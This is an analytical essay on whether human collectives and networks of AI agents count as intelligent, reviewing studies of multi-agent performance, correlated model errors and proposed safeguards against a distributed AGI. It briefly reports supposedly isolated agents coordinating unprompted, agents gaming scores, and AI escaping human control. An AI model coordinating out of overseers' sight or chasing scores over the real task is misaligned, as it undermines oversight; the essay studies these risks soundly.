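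The separation isn't complete, because someone had to recruit, pay and supply the army, and doing so from scattered offices took considerable organisation. On Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent's intelligence depends on whether it achieves its goals, and an army helps with that. How intelligent the Company was by this definition therefore depends on whether the army counts as part of the agent or part of its circumstances. Isolating the intelligence would require comparing the Company with rivals that had the same soldiers, money and legal rights. We have no such comparison, so the conquest of India is only weak evidence of the Company's intelligence, though it is strong evidence of its power.

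### One comparison, opposite conclusions

Weyl thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. He counts corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they have capabilities that individuals lack. He wants engineers to treat AI as another way to extend human relationships. He thinks AI systems that are separate from people are less useful, and also dangerous because they lack the feedback that would keep them stable.

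The statistician Cosma Shalizi used similar examples for nearly the opposite purpose. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), he calls markets and bureaucracies vast, inhuman information-processing systems with a "drive" to expand, but says they are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell later extended the comparison to language models, which compress an enormous body of writing much as a price compresses facts about supply and demand. Farrell concludes that none of these systems is intelligent or able to make choices on its own behalf. He and Shalizi call it a "category error" to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

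| | Weyl | Farrell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main examples | Corporations, democracies, religions, cultures | Markets, bureaucracies, democracies, print |
| Features selected | Abilities that no individual has; self-monitoring | Compressed summaries of what people know; no beliefs or goals of their own |
| Conclusion | Superintelligence is already here | Large models are not intelligent agents |

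Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Weyl says it depends on whether a system monitors itself and responds to information with an internal logic. Shalizi compares the systems with intelligence as people experience it. A democracy might meet Weyl's standard but not Shalizi's, even if both agree about how democracies work.

Neither conclusion follows from the similarities alone. If having abilities that no individual has were enough for superintelligence, ten therapists would qualify, because together they can see ten times as many patients as one. Weyl requires more than this, so each of his examples has to meet the further condition. A religion, for example, may or may not have a council that notices problems and responds to them.

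The argument from markets against AI agency has a similar gap. Markets show that a system can compress and use a great deal of human knowledge without being an agent, but not that every such system lacks agency. Farrell and Shalizi themselves point out that all organisms rely on simplified representations of their surroundings. Macaques, for example, use signals of submission to keep track of which animals would probably win a fight. Macaques are agents by most definitions and markets are not, so compression can't distinguish agents from non-agents.

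The case against agency therefore rests on what Farrell and colleagues say about the models directly. They argue that people and other animals perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their beliefs and form new goals, and that large models do none of this. They accept that an artificial system could in principle. Each system has to be judged separately, and the answer may be different for an AI agent than for the language model inside it. Farrell and Shalizi also cite research in which language models became less coherent the longer they reasoned. If that finding holds up, it supports their view independently of the analogy with markets.

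The choice of collective also matters, because it is much easier to imagine an artificial agent by starting from a corporation than from a market. List's argument for group agents applies quite naturally to firms, whereas a market has no board of directors and no target of its own. Shalizi (2023), in *On Shoggothim*, nevertheless includes both in the same family.

Shalizi also notes that markets and states, unlike language models, "actually run on human beings". A reader commenting on *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence*, a Language Log post about Farrell and Shalizi's essay in *The Economist*, objects that markets and bureaucracies would cease to exist if humanity did, while the AI that some people fear would not. For the question of whether AI could escape human control, this difference probably matters more than the similarity in how the systems compress information.

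The sociologist James Evans co-wrote the 2025 article with Farrell and others, which compares large models with markets and denies that they are intelligent agents. He is also first author on *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, which uses the history of human social organisation to predict what networks of AI agents will achieve. The two positions can be consistent, because a society of models might have abilities that a single model lacks. But the comparison with markets can't establish that prediction, which needs its own argument.

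## The argument from human collectives to AI systems

The case for expecting intelligence from groups of AI agents is largely historical. Evans and colleagues make it in a short essay that runs several steps together. Set out in order, the argument is roughly this:

1. Intelligence on a large scale, such as that of a state or a science, came from the way people organised themselves, and better brains had little to do with it.
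2. An organisation doesn't depend on who fills its roles, so AI agents could have one too.
3. People are now organising AI agents, and the agents are starting to organise one another.
4. Therefore an intelligence that belongs to the whole system, and exceeds that of any single agent, is emerging among AI agents.

A bolder version of the argument concludes that general intelligence may already exist in networks of agents, and that nobody has noticed because researchers test one model at a time. Evans and colleagues come close to this when they write that "the intelligence explosion is already here", although their description includes the people who work with AI.

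They support the first premise with a sequence of cases. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language then let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to rediscover all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over periods longer than any member's career. Their most vivid example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. They write that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

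Primates fit the premise badly. Research by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, which Evans and colleagues cite, relates a species' group size to the size of its neocortex, so individual brains grew along with the groups. The same is true of our ancestors, whose brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years. Writing and bureaucracy are better examples, because they spread far too quickly for brains to have changed much.

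The scribe's ignorance of the grain system also doesn't show that the system was more intelligent than the scribe. Drivers in a traffic jam don't understand the jam, and it isn't more intelligent than they are. The grain system would count as intelligent if it solved problems, such as feeding a city after a bad harvest, because of how it connected its scribes, stores and officials. It may well have done so. But other states with scribes and granaries suffered famine or collapsed, and we can't learn how often organisation produces intelligence from a list of successes.

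The second premise is more secure. Evans and colleagues point out that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined slots that different people can fill. AI agents could therefore fill such slots too, though they might not fill them well.

The third premise was doubtful until recently. Noam Brown, who works on cooperation between agents at OpenAI, compared the AI systems of June 2025 to cavemen because they worked in isolation. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to pursue goals together. In September 2026, the company announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem this way in a few days.

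Many systems called "multi-agent" are much less organised than that. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) compares them with older research on multi-agent systems, in which an agent has to control its own actions, take the initiative and deal with other agents. By that standard, many current systems are better described as distributed applications of a language model. A program that always sends a document to one model for a summary and then to another for translation is closer to an assembly line than to the *Palau*'s crew. Evans and colleagues themselves say that today's reasoning models produce a single conversation, like the transcript of a town hall meeting, and that almost none of the research on human teams has been applied to them. Much of the organisation their argument relies on therefore does not exist yet.

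### Predicting a collective mind and preparing for one

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) also start from firms and markets but draw a more cautious conclusion. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task that people can routinely perform. Most safety research assumes that AGI will arrive as one very capable model, but they argue that it might arrive as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them general, that pass each task to whichever agent is best at it.

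Part of the argument is economic. A frontier model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses have reason to use cheaper, specialised agents and software that directs work among them. Shared communication standards let agents find out what other agents can do. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and the patchwork may never form. If it becomes nearly free, general ability could develop gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better program for assigning work.

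Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a group of agents that writes a financial report. One agent plans the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures from them, and a fourth runs code to find trends. They say that this group has a capability that none of its members has. But the agents differ mainly in their tools, and a single agent with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code might write the same report. The example shows that the agents divide the work, but not that the work needed more than one agent.

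Their proposed test for a patchwork AGI is much better. A network would have to routinely solve tasks that none of its agents can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. They doubt that there would be a clear moment when a network becomes an AGI. They would also count networks that hire people for narrow jobs, as long as the agents set the goals and coordinate the work.

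The Google DeepMind researchers differ most from the bolder argument in what they want readers to do. They call the patchwork scenario "highly plausible" and ask for safeguards in case it happens, which takes far less evidence than claiming that it has happened. Suppose the chance of a harmful patchwork AGI is only 5%, and a £1 million safeguard would prevent £100 million of damage if one appeared. The safeguard would prevent £5 million of damage on average, so it is worth buying. But a 5% chance would not justify announcing that AGI is here. The team has made no such announcement and, according to a Russian news report, *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026), admits there is no convincing evidence yet of a system with the breadth and adaptability of general intelligence.

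### Human members were already intelligent

Every human collective in the historical argument consisted of people who were generally intelligent before they joined it. A tax clerk, for example, can also cook, comfort a child and learn a new trade. The history of bureaucracies therefore shows what organisation adds to general intelligence. The patchwork hypothesis depends on the further claim that organisation can produce general intelligence from members who lack it. The historical cases don't show this, so they can't prove the bolder argument's conclusion.

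Brains are a better precedent on this point, since they show that narrow parts, such as neurons, can form a generally intelligent whole. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to wire brains, so we can infer little from them about what agents will do after a few years of engineering.

The gap between people and agents has also narrowed quickly. In December 2025 Tomašev and colleagues wrote that no model came close to having all the abilities general intelligence requires, and that models could reason like doctoral students on hard problems but make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. They added that most models had a time horizon of under three hours on software tasks, meaning that they completed half the tasks that take a skilled person that long. By May 2026 the research organisation METR had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of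 Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. *Faster Horses*, a Cosmos Institute essay sympathetic to collective AI, mentions that some experienced observers already regard the older Claude Opus 4.5 as an early form of AGI.

Agents still seem weaker at choosing what to work on. A second Russian report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), describes nearly a thousand research agents whose papers scored higher than human papers on experimental rigour (an average of 9.02 out of 10 against 7.00) but lower on novelty (7.05 against 7.45). The judges were also AI systems, which is a reason for some caution about the scores. People set the general directions and budgets, and the agents often picked familiar topics.

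This difference counts less against the analogy as agents become more general. If agents have roughly the abilities of people, human history becomes a better guide to what organising them can achieve, which can support the claim that organisation makes capable agents more capable. But it becomes harder to argue that general intelligence belongs to the network, because each agent would already have it. A network of general agents that solves problems in law, biology and cookery may only be doing what one of its members could do more slowly.

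### Copies that make the same mistakes

Unlike twelve jurors, who have had different lives, twelve copies of a language model have had the same training, so they tend to be wrong about the same things. This matters most when a group pools its members' judgements, because shared errors do not cancel out. Voters who rely on the same misleading witness have the same problem.

A formula from statistics shows how much it can matter. Suppose *N* members each estimate something, their errors are equally large on average, and ρ is the correlation between any two members' errors. Their pooled estimate is about as reliable as one from this many independent members:

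*N*ₑ = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

Ten members count as ten independent ones if ρ is 0, and as one if ρ is 1. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.70 among copies of one small model, so ten copies count as 10/7.3, or about 1.4. Adding more copies barely helps, because the result approaches 1/ρ, or about 1.43, as *N* grows.

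They traced much of the correlation to a late stage of training, when developers teach a model to favour the kinds of answers people prefer. In one larger model, this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. Mixing models from different developers reduced it to 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The models were mostly small, and they answered two-option questions from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may have inflated the figures.

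Using larger models from different companies may not make their errors more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many pairs of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different providers. If that trend continues, the members of a group of AI agents could become less independent as the agents improve.

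It isn't enough to show that models share mistakes, because people do too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any claim of excessive agreement needs a baseline. Most models will miss a very hard question, and perhaps most people would too. A fair comparison with juries would give the same questions to groups of people and groups of models and measure whose errors overlap more.

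Shared errors damage some kinds of group work more than others. When ten copies of a model each read a different box of documents, it hardly matters that they would all read any given box the same way. This similarity matters a great deal when one copy checks another's summary, because the checker is likely to miss what the writer missed. A team of copies needs an equivalent of the *Palau*'s third bearing, such as a calculation that a program can verify or a checker with different training.

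Copies can also differ in what they have read and done since training. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* that an agent's behaviour depends on both its training and its interactions with other agents, as a person's depends on character and situation. In the study by Begin and colleagues, giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or specialist, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, but this still leaves ten agents worth about two independent ones. On balance, the correlation between copies counts against predicting that AI crowds will be as wise as human ones, but it is much weaker evidence about AI groups that divide their work.

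### Agents with nothing to lose

Human institutions are reliable in large part because their members have something to lose and will be around long enough to face the consequences of what they do. A witness who lies in court, for example, can go to prison. An AI agent usually has no money or career of its own, and if it does badly, its owner can delete it and start another.

The safeguards that Tomašev and colleagues propose indicate what groups of AI agents lack. They want each agent to have a permanent, unforgeable identity tied to a legally identified owner. Agents would build reputations, and before taking on risky work they would deposit money, to be forfeited if they behaved badly. Without such measures a "problem of many hands" arises, in which so many agents contribute to a harmful result that nobody can say who is responsible. Ferrarotti and colleagues raise a similar worry about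 agents that learn from one another. According to the Russian report on the DeepMind proposal, the infrastructure for these safeguards doesn't yet exist on the necessary scale, and people can copy or fake identifiers.

Evans and colleagues think that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a role, and they use a courtroom as an example. But the role of judge works partly because the person in it has sworn an oath, is named on the judgment, and can lose the job. All of this would still be true if another person took over as judge, but not if an AI agent did, unless someone built a substitute for these conditions.

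Having no personal stakes can also be an advantage for AI agents. With no career or salary to protect, an agent has less reason to inflate a harvest figure than officials had under Mao, or to look busy while others do the work. Training may give agents other habits, though, such as pursuing a high score at the expense of the real task. So the difference in stakes weakens the inference from reliable human institutions to reliable AI ones, but it is less informative about how capable a group of agents could be.

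### Cheap copies and fast messages

The remaining difference favours AI. A firm that needs another thousand engineers has to find, hire and train them, which takes years. Someone with enough computing power can quickly start another thousand copies of an agent, each with all the skills of the first. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents can exchange information very quickly, that copies of one model may have fewer conflicting aims, and that a coordinating agent could in principle deal with every member directly. A firm needs layers of managers because no director can talk to a thousand employees every morning, and if every pair of them had to talk, there would be 499,500 conversations.

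The coordinating agent has limits too. If a thousand agents each send it a 500-word report, it has half a million words to read, and language models can process only a limited amount of text at once. Someone then has to summarise the reports, which brings back layers of management and the loss of information they cause. Fast communication also spreads mistakes quickly. Hutchins's simulated groups did not always do better with more communication, and there is no obvious reason why AI agents would be different.

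Adding more copies of an AI agent may increase speed more than ability. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam accepts that many agents can get through many problems faster, but argues that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop. He admits that the data are limited and could change. If he is right, a million copies would have much the same strengths and limits as a large corporation.

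Even if easy copying turns out to be a huge advantage for AI groups, it doesn't support the argument from history. No human group has ever been able to double its membership in an afternoon, so human history can't show what effect this would have. Evidence for this advantage has to come from facts about computers and from experiments on agents. The argument that AI groups will succeed because they differ from human groups doesn't depend on the argument that they will succeed because they are similar.

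### When the resemblance comes from the training

Groups of AI agents often behave in recognisably human ways, such as forming communities, taking on roles and referring to themselves as a collective. This is not necessarily evidence that the process that made human societies intelligent has started again.

The trouble is that language models learned from human writing, which includes meeting minutes, forum arguments and many novels about people in groups. Ferrarotti and colleagues contrast them with the agents in earlier research, which began with no knowledge and had to learn to cooperate. Agents based on language models begin with rich expectations about social life, and developers sometimes add more. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) cites studies in which groups of agents showed human-like social behaviour after researchers gave them personalities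 or other social characteristics. OpenAI's agents also learned some of their teamwork from training that encouraged it.

The resemblance between honeybees and brains was informative because bees did not learn to inhibit one another by copying neurons. By contrast, a film actor who says "scalpel" and holds out a gloved hand is copying surgeons, so his perfect resemblance to one tells us nothing about whether he can take out an appendix.

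Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a certain group of agents has a problem-solving ability that its members lack when they work apart, and suppose we start by giving it a probability of 10%. We then observe that the agents have formed human-like communities. If *H* is true, we would expect to see this with a probability of 0.9. But imitation alone could easily produce it, so suppose we would expect it with a probability of 0.6 if *H* is false. By Bayes's rule, the new probability of *H* is

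(0.1 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09/0.63,

or about 14%. The observation does support *H*, but only slightly.

Now suppose that someone runs a test instead. The group solves a set of problems that the same agents, working separately with the same amount of computation, could not. If we would expect this result with a probability of 0.8 if *H* is true and 0.05 if it is false, the probability of *H* becomes

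(0.1 × 0.8)/(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.08/0.125,

which is 64%. The test is more persuasive even though *H* predicts its result less confidently than it predicts the communities. What matters is the ratio between the two expectations, which is 1.5 for the communities and 16 for the test.

The low ratio comes entirely from imitation. If the agents were simple robots that had never been exposed to human writing, the probability of seeing human-like communities when *H* is false might be only 0.05. Seeing them would then raise the probability of *H* from 10% to 67%. With language models, not seeing communities would be more informative than seeing them. On the original numbers, their absence would cut the probability of *H* from 10% to below 3%.

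Collecting more examples doesn't solve the problem either. Five independent observations with a ratio of 1.5 would together raise the probability to about 46%. But five communities of agents that learned from the same kind of text aren't independent, because if imitation explains the first, it probably explains the other four.

Defenders of the argument have a good reply to this. If models have learned from human writing how a committee catches errors or how a laboratory checks its results, a group of models that imitates those practices might get the benefits too. Evans and colleagues say something similar when they describe language models as human social intelligence in externalised form. Imitation is therefore no evidence against a real collective ability, but we have to test the group's results, because the agents would look competent whether or not the group had that ability.

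### Who has to prove what

Proponents of the bolder version of the argument often place the burden of proof on their critics. They claim that general intelligence has always depended on groups, institutions and tools, so anyone who insists that it must be located in a single model is drawing an arbitrary line and has to defend it.

This is a fair answer to someone who says that no group could ever be generally intelligent. Theiner and colleagues make the same demand of people who rule out group cognition in advance, and Legg and Hutter's functional definition gives no reason to exclude groups either. But sceptics usually make the more modest claim that no existing network of agents has been shown to be generally intelligent. Arguing that groups can't be ruled out doesn't answer that claim. Similarly, women can be chess grandmasters, and anyone who denies it owes an explanation, but nobody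 is therefore obliged to disprove the claim that a particular woman on a bus is one.

The suggestion that a general intelligence might exist unnoticed further weakens the argument, because any failure to find one can be attributed to our methods of looking. The suggestion could be true, since researchers do mostly test models one at a time, but its proponents need to state in advance what evidence would count against it.

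Defenders of the claim could agree to give it up if groups of agents, however large, kept failing at projects that last several weeks, cross several fields and require finding new tools along the way. They could also agree to give it up if such groups needed a person to rescue them every hour or so, since the general intelligence might then be the person's. Agreeing to these conditions would make the claim an ordinary but interesting hypothesis about machines. Defenders would also have to accept that human collectives such as the Roman Empire and the East India Company can't settle it.

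The burden of proof also depends on the decision. A regulator deciding whether to require safeguards doesn't have to wait for proof that a patchwork AGI exists, for the same reason that the £1 million safeguard was worth buying. A company that wants customers to trust a network of agents with hospital records should have to show that the network works. It is easy to assume that because a system's possible abilities justify safeguards, the system is also worth paying for.

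### Should people argue about AI by analogy at all?

Some critics would drop most analogies for AI, including those with human groups. They complain that people pick the comparison that suits them. Someone who wants to show that AI is dangerous may compare it with a chimpanzee that might one day attack the family that raised it. A golden retriever is also raised by a family, but it suggests the opposite. Either comparison can show that an outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. The critics' deeper complaint is that a vivid picture feels like a model of how AI works even when nobody has such a model. They would rather argue from how developers build, train and use the systems.

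Examples of human collectives are at least as easy to cherry-pick. The Royal Society and a parish council that has spent six years on a minor decision are both groups of people with roles, records and rules, so a person can cite whichever one fits their high or low expectations of AI groups.

One reply is that analogies are weak evidence, which people should use only until they have something better. A reference class is better. We could take all the organisations of a certain type, including those that failed, and count how many outperformed their best members, instead of choosing one impressive organisation. But people have to agree on what belongs in the reference class, and if they can't, they will end up arguing by analogy again. A tested model of how the agents interact is better than either.

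Other defenders argue that it makes no sense for critics to approve or ban particular comparisons, because whether an analogy is good depends on the point it supports. AI agents are like bureaucrats in that each can pass on a summary that leaves out something important. That comparison is fair in an argument about lost information, and the fact that AI agents have no pensions is no objection to it. This seems right, and it agrees with the principle that a similarity matters only if it is connected to the feature being inferred. It is also a problem for the historical argument, which moves from human groups in general to intelligence in general, usually without identifying the similarity that supports the inference.

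Getting rid of analogies would be difficult, because even predicting AI's future from its recent past compares a better-known system with a less-known one. Comparisons also have practical effects long before anyone has tested them. LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, a survey by Matthijs Maas, lists 55 ways of describing AI, from "brain" and "alien" to "the new electricity". One entry groups markets, bureaucracies and democracies, a comparison that draws policymakers' attention to bias and to whether a system serves the people it is meant to.

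Maas describes how such comparisons influence what engineers build, what researchers study, which problems governments take up and how officials frame them, and how courts apply the law. The American military's habit of calling the internet a "space", like land, sea and air, supported the creation of a separate Cyber Command. American law may protect a chatbot's maker from liability for what the chatbot says if a court decides that it is like a search engine, but the maker may be liable if the court decides that it creates its own content.

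These effects have limits. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read a description of crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing, while those who read about crime as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. But most people in the second group still preferred policing. Maas wants policymakers to ask which features a comparison brings out, which it hides, and what other comparisons were possible, rather than give up analogies or search for the one correct analogy.

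Those questions apply to the proposals for governing groups of agents. Tomašev and colleagues mostly treat the group as a market, and suggest taxes on agents that fill a shared database with useless text and "circuit breakers" like those that halt trading in a crash. Evans and colleagues draw more on courts and constitutions, and suggest that government AI systems should check private ones, for instance by auditing a company's hiring software for discrimination. Each remedy relies on an assumption from the human institution it copies. A tax changes a trader's behaviour because the trader wants to keep the money. It will change an agent's behaviour only if the agent's training makes it avoid costs, or if an owner who cares about the bill is monitoring the agent.

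## What direct tests of AI groups have found

Choosing a fair comparison is harder for a group of AI agents than for a group of people, because the amount of computation also matters. Four agents that exchange messages may use ten times as much computation as one agent working alone. If they get more answers right, the extra computation may be the whole reason, because a single model also tends to do better when someone runs it ten times and takes the most common answer.

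He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, deal with this by means of an "equal-budget ladder". They measure computation in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. If an agent working alone uses 10,000 tokens per question on average and a group uses 60,000, the group's budget is worth six independent agents. The group then has to beat three standards in order:

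- Level 1 is a single agent.
- Level 2 is a majority vote among as many independent agents as the group's tokens would pay for.
- Level 3 is pass@n for that number of agents, which is the probability that at least one of them is right.

A group that can't beat a single agent is at level 0. The third standard corresponds to the 17 quiz questions that Ann, Ben and Cara could answer between them, and it is usually much higher than the second. For example, if three independent agents are each right 40% of the time, a majority of them is right 35.2% of the time, but the chance that at least one is right (pass@3) is 1 − 0.6³, or 78.4%.

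Pass@n is the share of questions that at least one of n agents answers correctly, and no method of choosing among their independent answers can exceed it. Suppose someone collects answers from six agents and must submit one of them. Whether she counts votes, reads the agents' explanations or consults a judge, she will be wrong on every question that all six got wrong. A perfect judge would pick a correct answer whenever there was one, and so would score exactly pass@6. A group that scores higher must have produced correct answers that were not among the independent answers.

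The proof covers only rules that select one of the original answers, not rules that average them. The guesses of 17, 18 and 28 kilograms for the 20-kilogram suitcase average 21, which an examiner might accept even though all three guesses are wrong and nobody discussed them. This exception matters little for multiple-choice questions, since nobody can average options A and C.

Level 3 can also be a very strict standard. On a question with three options, six agents guessing blindly would have a pass@6 of about 91%, though nobody could use their guesses without already knowing which was right. Level 2 is often the more practical test for someone deciding whether to pay for a group, while level 3 is better for finding out where a group's advantage comes from.

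### When every agent sees the same question

A study by He and colleagues tested three existing ways of organising agents. In a debate, the agents read and respond to one another's answers; in the DeLM system, they share a message board; and in the AOrchestra system, a coordinator hands out subtasks. The agents were copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from February 2026 with about 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They worked on six sets of problems, which included graduate-level science questions, long documents and software repairs.

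None of the three methods reliably beat a majority vote with the same budget on any set of tasks. On the software repairs, debate scored 17 percentage points below the vote, AOrchestra 36 points below and DeLM 51 points below. Majority voting doesn't work when every piece of code is different, so the "vote" there was about as good as one agent's attempt, and the groups did worse than that. With a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, debate groups got 89.9% of the science questions right, which was not a confirmed improvement on one agent, while pass@n at the same budget was about 94.8%.

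He and colleagues explain that a message does little for a reader who already has all the evidence. Sometimes it does harm, because several confident agents can outvote the one that is right. The only arrangement that beat the vote in these tests added a reviewer to pick the best of the members' answers. A larger model in that role beat the vote on all four sets where they tried it, but a reviewer the same size as the members clearly did so on just one. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using a more capable reviewer.

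Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, had already found more mixed results with stronger models. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. The nine models, all now about a year old or older, included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Averaged across all combinations, working in groups changed performance by −0.3%, but this figure combines large gains with large losses. The table gives success rates for one agent, a team under an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work and combines the results), and a team whose members debate as equals.

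| Task | One agent | Orchestrator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 32% | 34.7% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Crafting objects in a game | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

The financial questions divide easily. One agent can read the regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. By contrast, a single agent needs only three turns to make a stone wall in the game, by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A team of agents assigned the recipe lookup to one member and the inventory check to another, although the lookup was instant and everyone could already see the inventory. Only the third member did anything necessary, and the messages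 used up effort that could have gone into the task.

Even in the financial result, most of the gain was possible without communication between the agents. Kim and colleagues also tested teams whose members never communicated, with a final program that simply joined their reports together. These teams improved on the single agent by about 57%, raising the success rate from 34.9% to roughly 55%. That is a gain of around 20 points, compared with 28 for the orchestrated team.

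This study bears on the claim that a whole outperforms its parts, but it tests only the first level of the ladder. It gave the single agent extra turns to match the team's total, and it did not compare the teams with a majority vote or pass@n. The researchers report that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens, so the matching, if anything, favored the teams. The software repair set and one other had only 20 problems each, so small differences there mean little.

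Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could do a task more than about 45% of the time. If that holds for newer models, teams will no longer be worthwhile for some of the tasks in the table, though people will presumably also give newer agents harder tasks. Kim and colleagues' statistical model picked the best arrangement of agents for 87% of the held-back cases. It was much worse at predicting how well an arrangement would perform, accounting for only about 37% of the variation.

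They report that teams without communication "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These numbers are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of how many more wrong answers the teams gave. On average, teams without communication succeeded 37.0% of the time and single agents 46.6%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often.

### When no agent has all the facts

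Groups did far better when He and colleagues split the evidence among the agents. They tested groups of four copies of Qwen3.8-27B on HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles for language models. In each profile, the facts that every agent has point to a wrong option out of three.

| What the agents did | Group correct | Budget, in independent agents | Pass@n at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted on a message board | 36.9% | 8.6 | 70.0% |
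| Debated for two rounds | 68.8% | 8.8 | 70.3% |
| Debated for three rounds, knowing that the facts were split | 84.1% | 11.1 | 73.2% |
| Forwarded their own facts word for word | 95.9% | 6.2 | 64.9% |

Forwarding facts scored 31 percentage points higher than pass@n and cost less than any other arrangement in the table. It also reached level 3 with both a smaller model and a somewhat larger one from the same family.

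The committee choosing between two candidates shows why sharing facts works better than sharing opinions. If members exchange conclusions, each hears three colleagues prefer the worse candidate and becomes more confident in the mistake, whereas exchanging facts can let them discover it. A study by He and colleagues found that an agent given every fact could still go wrong when the other agents had attached their arguments to the facts.

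This is strong evidence that a group can outperform its members working apart, but those members lacked most of the decisive facts. A single agent that had all of them, with the same budget, was right 94.2% of the time, about as often as the group. The experiment therefore shows that the agents can pool information divided among them, which Stasser and Titus's students mostly failed to do, but it gives little reason to prefer four fully informed agents to one. Pooling is most useful where the division can't be avoided, for example if two hospitals hold parts of a patient's history and neither may hand over the whole file.

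Work may also need dividing because there is too much for one agent to read. In a task called DocSweep, the answer to each question was spread across several documents, and each agent could take only 12 actions, too few to open all the documents. When four agents organised themselves, they often opened the same documents and answered 20.0% of the questions. When the researchers gave three of them separate shares of the documents and had the fourth combine the findings, the group answered 93.0%, at a slightly lower cost. Both groups used the same model, so the difference came from their organisation. The size of the gap also reflects the choice of questions, since the researchers kept only those that one agent limited to 12 actions nearly always failed.

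### Organisation that nobody assigned

The DocSweep agents organised themselves badly, but agents can sometimes do better. In another version of the HiddenBench experiment, each of the four agents had the right to read one message. The groups answered correctly 49.6% of the time when agents couldn't transfer this right to each other, and 67.7% of the time when they could. In about a third of the runs, one agent collected enough reading rights to see every fact and became a hub for the group.

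The researchers didn't tell the agents to form hubs, but they wrote rules that made a hub an obvious solution. The arrangement is a system-level property and it improved the group's accuracy, so it bears on the second and third of the four claims. But the agents spent much of their effort negotiating transfers and waiting for the hub. The same number of tokens could have run about 21 independent agents, with a pass@n of roughly 80%. The groups beat the majority vote but stayed well below the third level.

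It is also unclear how much the agents discovered by interacting. When the researchers asked the model to write instructions for its own group from the rules alone, it described the same kind of hub. Groups that followed those instructions were right 87.9% of the time on a slightly smaller set of tasks, and used less than half as many tokens. One copy of the model could apparently work out the organisation by itself, perhaps because human writing so often describes people reporting to a coordinator. The other five models the researchers tried, including one with over 100 billion parameters, rarely or never formed hubs.

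He and colleagues also trained a model on messages from its own groups, which taught the agents to share information without making them better at using it. They kept the opening messages in which an agent had passed on all its private facts, and trained the model to write more like them. After one round of training, an agent given every fact was no better at solving HiddenBench tasks alone (92.6% correct, compared with 92.7% before). But when the facts were split among the agents, groups improved by 17.7 percentage points on the tasks that agents could solve alone with all the facts.

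In a longer run on similar tasks, the groups' scores rose from 50.9% to 88.6% over five successive generations. An agent working alone with its share of the facts stayed below 18%. The groups' gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers had used the same tasks to choose which versions to keep. On a block-stacking puzzle where every agent could see the whole problem, the single agent improved along with the group, rising from 42.3% to 77.3%. No matching run trained agents on solo work, so it is unknown how much of that improvement required a group.

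Agents have also organised themselves outside experiments on teamwork. METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of supposedly isolated AI agents had coordinated with one another. This shows that agents may coordinate without being asked, but not that they solve problems better by doing so.

### Synergy without communication

Riedl studied whether agents can coordinate without talking to each other. Groups of ten agents running GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, played the number game in which the members' guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know how many others were playing, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. As in the human groups, members who all react in the same way keep overshooting, so they need different roles.

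Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The first only explained the game. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

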